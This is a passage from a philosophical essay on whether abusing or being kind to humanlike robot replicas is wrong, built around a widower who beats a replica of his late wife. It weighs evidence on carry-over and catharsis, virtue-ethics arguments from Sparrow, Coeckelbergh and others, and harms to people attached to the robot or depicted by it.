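None of this rules out a causal effect in some people, which a general antisocial tendency could easily hide. Better evidence would come from people who hurt animals for reasons other than cruelty. Amy Fitzgerald and colleagues (2009) studied 581 American counties and found that slaughterhouse employment was associated with higher arrest rates for violent crime, including rape, while employment in comparable industries was not. This fits Kant's view of butchers, but the figures are for whole counties and don't show that the slaughterhouse workers committed the crimes.

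The evidence about animals transfers poorly to replicas. An animal abuser knows that his victim suffers, while the widower believes that his replica does not. Courts and researchers also pick out people who have already done something seriously cruel, whereas many buyers of a robot on general sale would never hurt a dog. If people who are cruel to robots turn out to be more violent towards other people, the reason could be entirely that people already prone to violence are more likely to choose to be cruel to robots.

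### Venting anger

The argument that mistreating machines brings relief is based on an old idea called catharsis, that people can get rid of anger by acting it out on something harmless. The designer Michal Luria has proposed building objects for this purpose. Guingrich and Graziano describe a cushion that shakes when someone stabs it with sharp tools, and a proposal for a humanlike bust that reacts as if in pain when knives are thrown at it. Luria thinks a target gives more relief if it reacts.

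Most experiments on catharsis have found evidence against it. In 2002 Brad Bushman had 600 students each write an essay, then gave them insulting criticism that seemed to come from another student. Some hit a punching bag while thinking about the critic, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and some sat quietly. They could then blast the critic with loud noise. Those who had hit the bag while thinking about the critic were the angriest and most aggressive, and those who had sat quietly were the least aggressive.

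The widower is like the students who kept their critic in mind, because a robot with a human face makes it hard to think about anything but a person. But he may be angry with his employer while hitting something that looks like his wife, and Bushman's experiment does not show how that would affect the way he treats his son.

In 2024 Sophie Kjærvik and Brad Bushman pooled 154 studies of ways to manage anger. Activities that calm the body, such as breathing exercises, reduced anger by about 0.63 standard deviations. Activities that excite it, such as jogging or hitting things, had almost no effect on average. These results make it implausible to defend robot abuse as a way to relieve anger, although they don't show that hitting things generally makes people worse.

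These experiments used punching bags, which don't react, so they don't show whether Luria is right about targets that do. Guingrich and Graziano say that little if any evidence supports the idea. A reaction might satisfy an angry person sooner, or it might teach him that cruelty gets results. Anyone who wants to sell replicas for people to beat should have to find out which of these effects they have.

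### From a small average effect to a number of victims

Suppose mistreating replicas carries over slightly into how people treat each other. Imagine a million people who regularly mistreat replicas, and assume that 1% of them, or 10,000, would have assaulted someone this year even if they had never mistreated one. Assume also that their readiness for violence follows a bell curve and that only people above a certain threshold commit an assault. At a rate of 1%, that threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average.

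Now let mistreating replicas move everyone up by a tenth of a standard deviation. This is slightly less than a correlation of 0.06 would imply, and far too little for anyone to notice in a friend. The threshold is then only 2.23 standard deviations above the new average, and about 1.3% of people lie beyond it. That makes roughly 13,000 attackers instead of 10,000. (A shift of the same size in the other direction would prevent about 2,400.)

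These figures are invented, and the step from laboratory aggression to assault is the weakest part of the calculation. A small influence that makes people write curt emails may never lead anyone to throw a punch. Still, the example shows that a regulator shouldn't dismiss an effect just because it is tiny, since it could mean three thousand extra attackers.

On the same figures, a person picked at random from the million has an added risk of about 1 in 330 of assaulting someone that year. If that person beats a robot a hundred times a year, each beating adds a risk of about 1 in 33,000. That risk outweighs the pleasure of hitting a machine, so it supports a duty of the kind Flattery describes, but it makes each beating a minor wrong, comparable to a moment of careless driving.

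The average also hides large differences between people. With the same shift, a man who starts with a 10% chance of assaulting someone adds almost two percentage points, or 1 in 53. A woman who starts with a chance of 1 in 10,000 adds only about 1 in 21,000. So if carry-over works like this, the duty is hundreds of times stronger for him than for her. The widower, who lashes out when he is angry and lives with his son, has much more reason to avoid mistreating the robot than a calm engineer who lives by herself. But people prone to violence may be the least likely to recognise that they are.

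### A study that could settle the question

Lima and Morisseau call for controlled experiments combined with studies that follow people over time, and a convincing study would need both. Researchers could randomly assign adults to one of four groups for two months. The first group would regularly strike and insult a lifelike humanoid robot that pleads, and the second would do the same to that robot with its face covered and its voice off. The third would cooperate with the lifelike robot on household tasks, and the fourth would have no robot. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the robot's humanlike reactions matter or only the abuse itself. Comparing them with the other two would show whether any difference came from cruelty or from kindness, which the ChatGPT experiment could not show.

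Before and after the two months, the researchers would measure how strongly participants reacted to a person in distress, and whether they helped or harmed a stranger in a seemingly unrelated setting. People who lived with the participants could report on their temper without knowing which group they were in. The researchers would measure again six months later to see whether any changes had lasted. If desensitisation is the cause, reactions to the robot should weaken first, then reactions to people, and conduct should worsen most in participants whose reactions had weakened most. To test fairly whether the sessions provide relief, the researchers should also provoke some participants before a session and observe how they treat people straight afterwards.

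A study of this question would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between them. Assault is too rare to use as the outcome, so researchers would have to measure milder conduct, such as insults or refusals to help. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.3% in the share of people who commit assault would take about 20,000 people per group.

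The greater obstacle is ethical. If the hypothesis is true, the experiment will make some participants more dangerous to their partners and children, who have not agreed to take part. An ethics committee would probably exclude anyone with a history of violence, but the effect is likely to matter most in those people. The committee could hardly let researchers give a grieving man a replica of his wife to beat with a poker, or run the equivalent experiment on five-year-olds, even though Levy's worry is about children.

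Researchers could avoid much of this by trying to reduce abuse instead of causing it, since some owners will mistreat their robots anyway. A manufacturer could send half of these owners, chosen at random and with their agreement, a software update that makes the robot stop responding when someone hits or insults it. Guingrich and Graziano already recommend that AI systems ignore abuse, and Gu and colleagues propose comparing systems that differ in how submissive they are. If the owners with the update became gentler with the people around them, that would be good evidence that the abuse had been doing harm.

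A null result would be less informative, since years of abusing the robot might already have done the damage. The update would also have to avoid lecturing people, because Lima and Morisseau warn that users who feel a machine is trying to control them may behave worse out of defiance. A man who can no longer get a reaction from his robot might also try to provoke his son instead. The researchers would need to check on the households from the first week and be ready to reverse the update.

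## Cruelty and kindness to a replica as matters of character

If mistreating replicas has no effect on how people treat each other, the carry-over argument fails, and the widower can say that what he does with his poker is nobody else's business. Virtue ethicists, whose tradition goes back to Aristotle, can still object because they judge an act by the character it comes from. They ask what kind of person would do it, and whether a good person would.

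The objection could rest on either of the claims about character in Kant's lectures. The formative claim is that beating the robot makes the widower crueller, and the expressive claim is that it shows he is already cruel. Like carry-over, the formative claim is about cause and effect, but the effect is on his own character, which could get worse without anyone else suffering, for example if he died soon afterwards. On the expressive claim, the beating only shows what he is like, so he need not become any less cruel by stopping, for example if he puts the poker down only because the doorbell rings.

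### The robot dog and the two butlers

In February 2015 the robot maker Boston Dynamics released a video of a four-legged robot called Spot. To show how well it kept its balance, a man kicked it hard in the side, and it staggered and recovered. Many people commented that they felt sorry for it or that the kick was cruel. *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (Sparrow, 2020) begins with this reaction and then describes harsher cases.

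In one of them, the robot looks much more like a real dog, and it flinches, cowers and cries out. A man beats it in a growing rage and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. He owns the robot and bought it for this purpose. In another, a man has two robot butlers, one black and one white. He is polite and gentle to the white one, but he orders the black one around, swears at it and sometimes beats it viciously. Sparrow suspects that many people will find this both racist and wrong. (He also imagines someone abusing a robot built to look like a former partner, which raises the separate question of harm to the person depicted.)

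The example of the butlers is stronger than that of the robot dog. A man might beat a robot dog for many reasons, but if his black butler and his white butler differ only in colour, it is hard to explain why he treats them differently except by his attitude to black people. We can draw this conclusion without predicting that he will ever mistreat a human being.

Sparrow argues that "only a cruel person would take pleasure" in torturing a robot, so the act is vicious even if it has no further effects. He wants an argument that doesn't predict such effects because the debate about violent fantasy has split into two camps that scorn each other.

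Sparrow holds that characteristic thoughts, emotions and fantasies are part of what virtues and vices are, not just fallible evidence of them. Suppose a man spends his evenings happily imagining a neighbour's child in pain. Something is wrong with him even if he is always kind to the child, and no study of his later conduct could show otherwise. If enjoying a replica's screams is like this, the null results from research on video games don't count against Sparrow's argument.

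### Whether cruelty needs a victim

A critic could say that the widower is not being cruel, because cruelty means enjoying suffering or not caring that one causes it, and he knows that the Anna robot does not suffer.

Sparrow compares cruelty to robots with attempted murder. We think a failed attempt is nearly as bad as a murder, even if it could never have succeeded, because the motive is the same. Cruelty to a robot also never hurts its target, but it still expresses a cruel disposition.

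This comparison works for someone who thinks the robot can feel. A man who points a gun at his enemy and pulls the trigger, not realising that it is empty, has tried to kill him. If he knew it was empty, he has not tried to kill anyone, however nasty the gesture. The widower is like the man who knew, because he knows that the robot can't feel. In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) makes the related argument that vice has to be intentional, so a vicious person needs some knowledge of the world and of the object of harm.

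Sparrow has a better answer in his discussion of a bystander who winces when someone kicks a robot dog. He says the wince can be evidence of kindness because it may come from concern for real dogs, which the robot represents. If so, a man's pleasure in beating a replica can also be directed at what it represents. The man doesn't believe that a woman is suffering, but he enjoys the thought of it. Cruelty would then require only an imagined victim. This seems right about a sadist, and it explains the case of the butlers, whose owner despises black people rather than a type of machine.

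Sparrow accepts that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is unethical. This need not condemn most readers of murder mysteries, who enjoy the puzzle rather than the victim's pain. But it means we have to know what a person is enjoying before we can call them cruel, and this is often hard to see from outside. Someone who smashes a humanoid robot in front of friends might be enjoying its cries, the flying parts or the attention.

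In an earlier paper, *Robots, rape and representation* (2017), Sparrow argued that what an action represents depends on how the relevant community understands it, not on what the person doing it intends. But the more an act's meaning depends on the community, the less we can learn from it about the character of the person who does it. Someone who doesn't share the community's understanding could, without a cruel thought, do something that everyone else sees as a depiction of cruelty.

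### Blows without enjoyment

The man who kicked Spot was demonstrating that it could keep its balance, and nothing suggests that he enjoyed hurting anything. He was therefore not cruel by Sparrow's test, although many viewers thought he was. Sparrow's argument explains the beaten robot dog and the butlers better than it explains the kick, which was the case it started from. Viewers who called the kick cruel may have misread the man's motive, or reacted to the sight of the kick without considering his motive.

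An actor who beats a replica on stage in a play about domestic violence is also innocent by this test, as long as he takes no pleasure in the idea of the beating. Some philosophers think such a scene still needs a justification. In *Contextual negation by moral opposition*, Mulert (2026) argues that simulating a wrong expresses disrespect for the real people who suffer it, and is therefore wrong unless something outweighs this. She thinks this holds even for someone who lives and dies alone on a desert island. But she also argues that context can redeem a simulation if it affirms the values that the simulated act violates. The play could do this by making the audience take the victim's side. Mulert's main example is role-play between consenting adults, who negotiate limits and can stop at any time. She thinks robots built for simulated rape can never have such a context, because only one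 person is involved.

A four-year-old might twist the Anna robot's arm to see whether it will cry, and then do it again. She is curious, and she may not know whether the robot can feel. It would be odd to say that she has revealed a cruel character, since her character has hardly formed. The formative claim gives her parents more reason to worry, because she might learn that making someone cry is interesting. They would also have reason to worry if she thought the robot was in pain and carried on.

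The widower is a harder case because he beats the robot out of anger and may hate every minute of it, so Sparrow's remark about pleasure does not apply to him. But he may still show a vice other than cruelty. Monash University's *The future of sex?*, a summary of Sparrow's work on sex robots, reports that he thinks their abuse can reveal a person to be "sexist, intemperate and cruel". The widower is at least intemperate, since he can't control his temper. That is a less serious charge, and it would apply equally if he beat the kitchen cupboards with the poker. A more serious charge would require showing that he was angry with Anna, or with women, and wanted to see one of them beg.

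### Habits that form below reflection

Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) argue in *Sympathy for Dolores* that abusing a robot both expresses a bad trait and reinforces it, so the abuser harms himself.

To explain why robots affect character when cars and power tools don't, they draw on social recognition theory, which studies how being acknowledged by others shapes people's sense of who they are. A father comes to see himself as a father partly because his family treats him as one. A social robot is built for exchanges of this kind. It responds to its owner's moods and seems to acknowledge him as someone who matters. The owner has real feelings about this acknowledgement even though it is simulated.

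Cappuccio and colleagues think the main danger is a sense of entitlement. The robot treats its owner as a master, even if he lacks the wisdom or responsibility normally expected of someone in authority. It obeys him, never questions him and takes no offence. Over the years he may come to expect the same from everyone. On this account, the widower's character could get worse without his ever touching the poker, simply from living with a version of Anna who always agrees with him.

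An obvious objection is that the owner knows the robot is a machine. Aristotelians call the ability to see how to act well in a particular situation practical wisdom, and a person needs very little of it to distinguish a robot from a wife. So a sensible owner should be able to enjoy the robot's company without becoming conceited.

Cappuccio and colleagues reply that this treats character as if deliberate reasoning controlled it. In their view, character is a mixture of reflection and habit, and habits form largely outside a person's awareness and control. A person can guide his habits by choosing what he practises, but he can't decide that something he does every day won't affect his character. They also argue that a wise person has emotions that respond well to situations, and acquires them through practice, so practical wisdom is not a calculation set against emotion. They warn that someone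 who trains himself to feel nothing for a robot may damage the sympathy he needs for people, because he uses the same social abilities with both.

These replies show that knowing the robot is a machine does not guarantee protection, but one of the paper's own examples suggests that it helps. A worker whose job is to dismantle old social robots, or to kick new prototypes as they walk to test their stability, gets used to seeing them as machines. Cappuccio and colleagues do not blame him for refusing to empathise because, they say, he has never had a social relationship with these robots and his task requires him not to develop one. If a person can learn to see a lifelike robot as equipment, then how he thinks about it affects which habits he forms. Perhaps the widower could learn this too, though he would be starting after years of saying good morning to his robot.

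They contrast the worker with a child whose parents can no longer afford to maintain her robot dog. They think the parents should be careful, perhaps holding a funeral, because telling her that it was only a machine would teach her to suppress an attachment that reflects well on her. Motive and setting also matter for adults. Cappuccio and colleagues would judge a man who abuses sex robots for pleasure differently from one who does the same things in a supervised programme to overcome violent tendencies. Given the evidence on catharsis, such a programme might not work, but joining it would show better character than abusing the robots for pleasure.

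They admit that there is little empirical evidence of this kind of corruption. The formative half of their account therefore needs the same sort of evidence as carry-over does, and the research described so far doesn't provide it. The expressive half doesn't depend on such evidence.

### Companions that people own

Cappuccio and colleagues find a contradiction in the idea of a social robot. Its makers encourage the owner to treat it as a companion, but its status as a product also encourages him to treat it as a tool. The widower, for example, can say goodnight to the Anna robot and list it for sale in the morning. They call this the "anthropomorphizing while dehumanizing" paradox and compare the relationship to slavery. They suggest that robot slaves might corrupt their owners more than human slaves did, because a human slave could at least make a master feel questioned.

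One solution would be to make robots less humanlike, but then they could not serve as companions. Another would be to encourage owners to care about their robots, but an owner who cares too much can't use the robot for its purpose or dispose of it when it wears out. Cappuccio and colleagues find neither satisfactory and leave the problem open.

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, think that people who call robots slaves are mistaken, because nobody can dehumanise something that was never human. To think of a robot as a slave, a person must first have imagined it as a human being. They compare the robot to the actor in Milgram's obedience experiments. Some of the volunteers believed that they had badly hurt or even killed him, and one checked the death notices in the local newspaper. They thought they had done something terrible, although they had done nothing to him. Similarly,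 Birhane and van Dijk say, someone who treats a robot as a slave does it no injustice, though he may turn himself into a slave owner and society may have reasons to object.

This fits the assumption that the Anna robot feels nothing, and it is compatible with the expressive claim. But the comparison also shows that the person's beliefs matter a great deal. Milgram's volunteers thought the shocks were real, whereas the widower doesn't think the robot is in pain, so in his own view he has not hurt anybody. Birhane and van Dijk's comparison counts against him only to the extent that he takes the robot for a woman while he is hitting it.

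Navon (2021), in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, proposes a way to resolve the paradox while keeping the word "slave". Navon rejects human slavery in any form, but thinks that a person can own a robot servant virtuously. He takes his model from the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who wrote that the law allowed a master to work a slave hard, but virtue required him to share his food, speak calmly, listen to complaints and never humiliate the slave by word or hand. A robot needs no food, but its owner can say "please" and "thank you" and refrain from shouting at it or hitting it.

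Navon thinks courtesy keeps the owner from becoming callous and the label "slave" keeps him from becoming too attached. If the owner starts to think of the relationship as real, the label will remind him that he would then be a slaveholder. He finds that idea repugnant, so he will remember that he is dealing with a machine.

Frederick Douglass, who was born into slavery, described a kind and tender-hearted mistress whom slaveholding made fierce, and his account is a problem for Navon's argument. Navon answers that she grew hard because her society taught her that she must treat a slave as property, not because she owned one. He adds that an obedient machine would never give its owner a reason to impose his will. But that obedience worries Cappuccio and colleagues, who think people become arrogant when nothing resists them.

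The courtesy is the more convincing half of Navon's proposal, because it requires no sacrifice from the owner and keeps them from practising contempt. Calling the robot a slave is riskier. Anna's son might recoil from the word and remember that the robot is a machine, as Navon hopes. But he might also get used to calling something with his mother's face a slave, which would not obviously make him more virtuous.

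### Why kindness might not count

Navon assumes that being polite to a robot is good for a person's character. Sparrow doubts that it is good in itself, and argues that "kindness" to a robot is not kindness. He imagines someone who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for "walks", cuddles it and gives it "treats". He finds nothing to admire in this, and thinks other people shouldn't either. He does not deny that practising on a robot might make someone kinder to real dogs.

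Part of Sparrow's explanation is that virtue is precarious. Aristotle observed that there are many ways to go wrong and few to go right, so an apparent virtue is more likely to be false than an apparent vice. Overlooking a vice also does more damage than overlooking a virtue. We therefore have reason to be stricter about praise than about blame, and he thinks we are strictest about attempts. A hopeless attempt at murder still looks murderous, whereas a hopeless attempt to help makes us wonder how much the helper cared, since someone who really wanted to help would have found out how.

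This justifies praising kindness to robots less than we condemn cruelty to them, but not withholding praise altogether. Sparrow acknowledges this and adds another argument. He agrees with Aristotle that every virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes knowing how the world works. Kindness aims to make things go better for creatures that can benefit. A wise person knows that a robot can't benefit, so someone who is kind to it lacks the wisdom that real kindness requires. Vice doesn't require practical wisdom, so someone who lacks it can be as cruel as anyone else.

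The one exception is that kindness to a robot may be genuine when someone reasonably mistakes it for a person or an animal. A new neighbour who hears the Anna robot begging and runs in to protect it shows courage and compassion, even if she later discovers that she rescued a machine. Sparrow allows that we could judge practical wisdom by the facts rather than by what a person could have known, and by that standard even the neighbour would fall short. That seems too harsh. In 2020 he expected such mistakes to be rare and brief because engineers were far from building robots that convincing. Convincing replicas would make such mistakes much more common.

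Others think that kindness to robots can itself be a fault. Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* argues that treating robots as human leads people to make poor decisions about resources and responsibility. Bryson's worry would be justified if Anna's son spent his savings on repairing the robot while his aunt could not afford to heat her flat.

### Coeckelbergh's replies

Coeckelbergh accepts that people may be quicker to condemn than to praise, but says it doesn't follow that they should be. Perhaps they ought to praise kindness more, including kindness to robots. This is a fair answer to an argument from how people usually judge. It works less well against Sparrow's reasons for distrusting apparent virtue, which are meant to show that it is sensible to be slower to praise.

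He also argues that vice needs practical wisdom as much as virtue does, since a person can't deliberately do wrong without knowing something about means, ends and the thing they intend to harm. Sparrow can grant that a cruel man needs some know-how to succeed, because what Sparrow condemns is the desire to see something suffer, which requires no know-how.

A more serious problem for Sparrow is to explain why an imagined victim is enough for cruelty if an imagined beneficiary is not enough for kindness. The best reply is to compare two daydreamers. One spends his evenings imagining that he gives money to the poor, but never gives any. The other spends his evenings imagining that he beats the poor, but never does. The first man is not generous, but there is something vicious about the second. Being generous requires helping somebody, or at least trying to, whereas a person can be malicious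 in imagination alone. This supports Sparrow's asymmetry without relying on reactions to robots.

Coeckelbergh's most practical suggestion is that people can train themselves to be kind through simulation, as pilots train in flight simulators. Someone might deliberately practise patience on a robot in order to become more patient with people. He would know what he was doing, so he could hardly be accused of lacking practical wisdom. Sparrow could accept this. A pilot in a simulator gets real training without flying anywhere, and practising on a robot could likewise be wise, and even admirable, without being an act of kindness to anyone. Whether such practice makes people kinder is another causal question.

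Coeckelbergh also asks how much illusion it takes to rule out virtue. If any false belief were enough, a person who was kind to a cat but wrong about what it was thinking would show no virtue, which is absurd. Sparrow would have to say that only certain beliefs matter, presumably those about whether the creature can benefit at all. Even then, some people who are kind to robots have no false beliefs. Anna's son knows that the robot feels nothing when he straightens its collar. Sparrow could say he is letting a representation take the place of reality, but people who tend a grave don't think the dead person feels it, and we don't usually call them confused. Sparrow says it is hard to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real dogs, but it is much easier to see how straightening the collar could express a son's love for his mother. Any virtue in that would be devotion to her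 rather than kindness to the robot.

Virtue ethics appealed to writers on robots because it let them criticise abuse without first settling what robots are like inside. Yet Sparrow relies on what robots are like inside when he denies that kindness to them is a virtue. Coeckelbergh sees a double standard here, and asks who gets to decide what is real, given that companies sell robots as friends and that powerful people have often denied the needs of others. The double standard is not obviously a fault, because if cruelty is about a person's attitude and kindness is also about someone's good, then facts about the recipient should matter more for kindness. But the question of who decides does matter once someone applies Sparrow's argument to real machines, because nobody can simply stipulate that they lack feeling.

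### A test of the asymmetry

Sparrow had not tested how many people share his intuitions, though he said that audiences at his talks seemed to. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) ran the first experiment on the question in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They wrote forty short stories about how people treat robots, one for each of the four classical virtues (prudence, justice, courage and temperance) at each of ten levels of moral permissibility. In one of the worst, a man rapes a humanoid robot as it cries. In milder ones, a woman trips a cleaning robot and laughs, or shares her umbrella with a robot that can't get wet. In one of the best, a woman runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken arm.

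After exclusions, the researchers had answers from 146 adults in the United States. Each read the four stories at a single level and rated the character of the person in each story on 24 statements, using a scale from 1 to 10. They then rated whether the behaviour in each story was permissible, whether it was right, and whether it deserved praise or blame.

Wang and colleagues plotted the virtue ratings against the permissibility ratings. If Sparrow were right about how people judge, the curve should rise steeply through the cruel acts and flatten among the kind ones. A cubic curve fitted best of those the researchers tried, explaining between 50% and 55% of the variation. They classed cubic curves as symmetrical and concluded that participants had praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

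The type of curve does not show that praise and blame balance. Every cubic is symmetrical about its middle point, in that it looks the same after a half-turn. But praise and blame balance only if that point lies where people are neutral, and it can lie anywhere. Wang and colleagues also class quadratic curves as symmetrical, although a quadratic could bend in the way Sparrow's view predicts.

Other figures in the paper support its conclusion better. A quadratic fitted hardly any better than a straight line (for courage, it explained 49.2% of the variation, compared with 48.9% for the line), so there was little sign of an overall bend. Across all the stories and virtues, the average virtue ratings were about 3.1 at the least permissible level and 7.9 at the most permissible, equally far from the scale's midpoint of 5.5. One level in from each end, the averages were 3.7 and 8.3, so the praise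 was, if anything, stronger than the condemnation.

Caution is still warranted because the three questions about permissibility had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of only 0.288, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. People's answers to the three questions were only weakly related, although the questions were supposed to measure the same thing. The answer scale may have confused people, since it ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and the questions began with "how". Oddly, the combined score still correlated with the virtue ratings at 0.65 to 0.70, when a reliability that low should normally limit the correlation to about 0.54. Either the figure understates how reliable the questions were, or a general impression of each story influenced both sets of answers.

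The virtue ratings had the opposite problem. The four virtues correlated above 0.9 with one another and formed a single factor, so participants seem to have been judging whether the person was good or bad overall. They rated statements about, for example, whether the person takes the initiative to achieve goals or seeks advice before important decisions, rather than statements directly about kindness or cruelty.

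The stories also tested more than attitudes to machines that feel nothing. In one story about bad behaviour, a supervisor ignores safety warnings and a robot injures a human worker. In another, a man shuts a lift door on a robot pushing a baby in a stroller. In one story about good behaviour, a researcher gives away his repair methods for everyone to use. Participants may have been reacting to the harm or help to people. Several of the robots also cried or expressed gratitude, which might have led participants to imagine that the robots had feelings. A fairer test would use matched pairs of cruel and kind acts that affect only a robot, and would state plainly that the robot can't feel.

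Even a perfect survey could not settle whether kindness to robots is a virtue. Sparrow's claim is about how people should judge, and he gives reasons for it. If observers praise a woman for risking her life to save a robot's arm, he can reply that they are making the same mistake she made. If they had condemned cruelty more than they praised kindness, they might only have been reacting more strongly to bad things, as people generally do, and that would not justify the difference. The survey does weaken one part of his case, because he wrote mainly for people who already share his intuitions, and there may be fewer of them than he thought.

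### From a vice to a duty

A claim about character doesn't by itself establish a duty. We can judge the widower's character by the expressive claim, but it doesn't yet follow that he should put down the poker, since doing so won't make him a better man. Virtue ethicists usually add that a person should act as someone with good character would. A Kantian could say that he owes it to himself not to act on cruelty even when he feels it. Kant called tormenting animals demeaning to ourselves, but it was unclear why beating something that feels no torment would be demeaning. On Sparrow's argument, it is demeaning to take pleasure in the thought of someone's torment.

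This gives the widower a duty that holds even in secret, even on the last night of his life, and whatever the research on carry-over shows. But the duty is only to avoid acting from certain motives. He may not beat the robot for the pleasure of hearing Anna's voice beg, though he may let an engineer hit it to test its joints.

If Sparrow is right about kindness, the widower has no matching duty to care for the robot. Concern for his own character wouldn't require him to repair it, talk to it or keep it. If its battery is running down and it asks him in Anna's voice to plug it in, he may walk past, as long as he doesn't enjoy the request. Cappuccio and colleagues would ask more of him if he has come to treat the robot as a companion, because they think neglecting it could harden him. Navon would at least expect him to say "thank you" to it.

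## Harm to people who are attached to the replica or whom it depicts

Concern for his own character may not oblige the widower to recharge the robot. But suppose the robot would lose its memory, including three years of conversations with Anna's son, if its battery ran out. The son would be heartbroken, and his father could easily prevent this by plugging the robot in, so he surely owes it to his son to do so.

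Coeckelbergh includes this kind of reason among four conditions under which people should give a robot what he calls indirect moral standing. Any one of them is enough:

1. Other people would see someone who mistreated the robot as a bad person, or as a danger to human beings.
2. A person has become attached to the robot and has feelings for it.
3. A person plays or works with the robot, and it is good or necessary that they carry on.
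4. The person who deals with the robot seriously doubts whether it lacks moral standing of its own.

Coeckelbergh calls the standing indirect because it comes entirely from the human beings who relate to the robot. Philosophers who reserve the term "moral standing" for beings that count for their own sake would say he has listed four grounds for indirect duties. In the condition about doubt, he urges caution, pointing out that dogs would have fared better in Kant's time if owners who half suspected that their dogs mattered had acted on the suspicion. The condition doesn't apply to the widower, who is certain that his robot feels nothing.

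To explain the condition about attachment, Coeckelbergh imagines a care robot that comforts a patient. A visitor who thinks the robot is a mere machine should still not hit it, out of respect for the patient's feelings, even though the robot only appears to care about her. The visitor owes this duty to the patient because he could hurt her, so she can release him from it, as the owner of the watercolour could release her friend.

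### Distress, loss and insult

The beatings distress the son. If they wreck the robot, he also loses a companion. Anna's sister would be glad to see the robot scrapped, but she may feel that beating it insults Anna and the family. Distress, loss and insult often occur together, but keeping the beatings secret would prevent only some of them.

Mistreating a replica distresses people only if they know about it. If the widower beats the robot while his son is abroad and then repairs the dents, he still risks upsetting his son, because a neighbour might mention the noise or the robot might describe the beating when the son returns. But this reason not to beat the robot weakens as the chance of discovery falls.

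Someone can suffer a loss without knowing its cause. If the robot is gone when the son comes home, he will miss it even if his father tells him that it broke down. If the father beats the robot but it still works, the son loses nothing. The case is harder if the father smashes the robot, buys an identical body and loads the previous night's backup. The son has lost nothing if he valued only the comfort, but if he valued the particular robot that sat beside him after the funeral, he has lost it without knowing. Whether this makes his life worse depends on whether a life can be made worse by something the person never experiences, which philosophers dispute.

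Insult is the harm that depends least on anyone finding out. Someone who mocks you behind your back has insulted you even if nobody ever tells you. But Anna is dead, and people disagree about whether anyone can wrong the dead. People who think a man wrongs his mother by breaking a promise he made at her deathbed should find it easy to believe that beating Anna's likeness could wrong Anna. Others will say that only her living relatives can be insulted. Some people who make replicas of the dead act as if they still owe the dead something. *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) describes a woman who made a chatbot of her grandmother and deliberately kept private family matters out of it.

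### A robot that looks like you

Sparrow imagines that your former partner builds a realistic robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. He finds it hard not to think this would be wrong, even if you never found out. In this case the person depicted is alive, and nobody is attached to the robot.

One explanation is that the act shows a vice in your former partner, as it would if he had invented the robot's face. But he also seems to wrong you in particular. If you found out, you would resent it on your own behalf, not merely think less of him as you might of a stranger in the news. Your permission would also matter, and the law in many places gives people some control over the use of their likeness. He therefore owes it to you not to do this, by De Kenessey's tests of resentment and release.

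A critic could reply that your former partner might have imagined the same scene without wronging you, even if you found the thought unpleasant. The robot may be worse because it puts a copy of your body under his control for a purpose you would refuse. But a man who throws darts at a photograph of his former wife also uses her likeness in a way she would refuse, and it is less clear that he wrongs her. The insult probably gets worse as the likeness gets closer and the treatment more intimate, so the change from an ugly thought to a wrong is gradual.

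In a footnote, Sparrow denies that your distress at the robot could be the basic reason it is wrong. He says that if your former partner's conduct were not wrong on other grounds, it would be unclear why it should upset you so much, and your being upset would not be a reason to criticise him.

Some kinds of distress plausibly give other people little or no reason to change what they do. Suppose a man is outraged because his neighbours have married across religious lines. His outrage depends on his belief that they have done wrong. They haven't, so his outrage gives them little or no reason to live differently.

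Fear doesn't fit Sparrow's claim so well. You might be upset because the way your former partner uses the robot shows what he would like to do to you. That fear would be sensible even if using the robot were not wrong in itself, and he has a reason not to frighten you.

### Keepsakes

Objects of sentimental value are a more serious problem for Sparrow's claim. Suppose a man who never cooks inherits his mother's handwritten recipe cards. He knows his sister has loved them since she was a child. He could post them to her, but he burns them to free a drawer. Burning old cards is not wrong in itself, and these belonged to him, but he has treated his sister badly.

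Sparrow could reply that burning the cards was wrong for a different reason, namely that it was inconsiderate. But it was inconsiderate only because the sister loved them, and her attachment was her brother's only reason to keep them.

Unlike the neighbour's outrage, the sister's distress doesn't depend on a belief that anyone has done wrong. She would have grieved even if a burst pipe had ruined the cards. The neighbour would stop being outraged if he came to think the marriage was innocent.

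Anna's son would grieve if lightning destroyed the robot, so his attachment gives his father a reason not to destroy it, even if nobody has first shown that destroying it is wrong. Anna's sister is closer to the case Sparrow had in mind. She doesn't want the robot, and the beating upsets her because she sees contempt for Anna in it. Her distress is a reason to criticise the widower only if he really does insult Anna or her family. Sparrow's footnote therefore seems right about distress at an insult but wrong about grief at a loss.

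The duty might protect only the attached person's feelings, or it might also protect the thing they care about. Suppose the brother burns the cards and gives his sister convincing forgeries, which she treasures for the rest of her life. Most people would think he has wronged her, but this may be because he deceived her. If he burns the cards and she never asks about them again, it is less clear that he has wronged her. The case for a duty that goes beyond feelings is therefore weaker than it first looks.

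Sweeney would object to comparing a robot to a keepsake. She thinks people are attached to robots much as they are to fictional characters. Some characters stay with us almost like friends, she says, but we don't make life decisions out of concern for them. If the son's attachment is like that, his father doesn't have to rearrange the household because of it. But a reader can reread a book after a favourite character dies, while the son can't ask a deleted robot anything. Whether people experience the loss of a machine as more than the end of a story is partly an empirical question.

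### Robots that soldiers sent towards bombs

People can become attached to machines that look nothing like a human. Carpenter (2013), in *The Quiet Professional*, interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists about the robots they used every day. They all described the robots as tools or machines, but many also gave them names. One junior soldier called his team's robot Danielle so he would have a woman to cuddle in the truck at night.

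When a bomb destroyed a robot, one of them described a sense of loss, though nowhere near what he would feel if a friend were wounded. Another remembered being angry and a little melancholy, but also glad that the bomb had hit the robot and not the team. Armstrong reports in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* that some said they had held a funeral.

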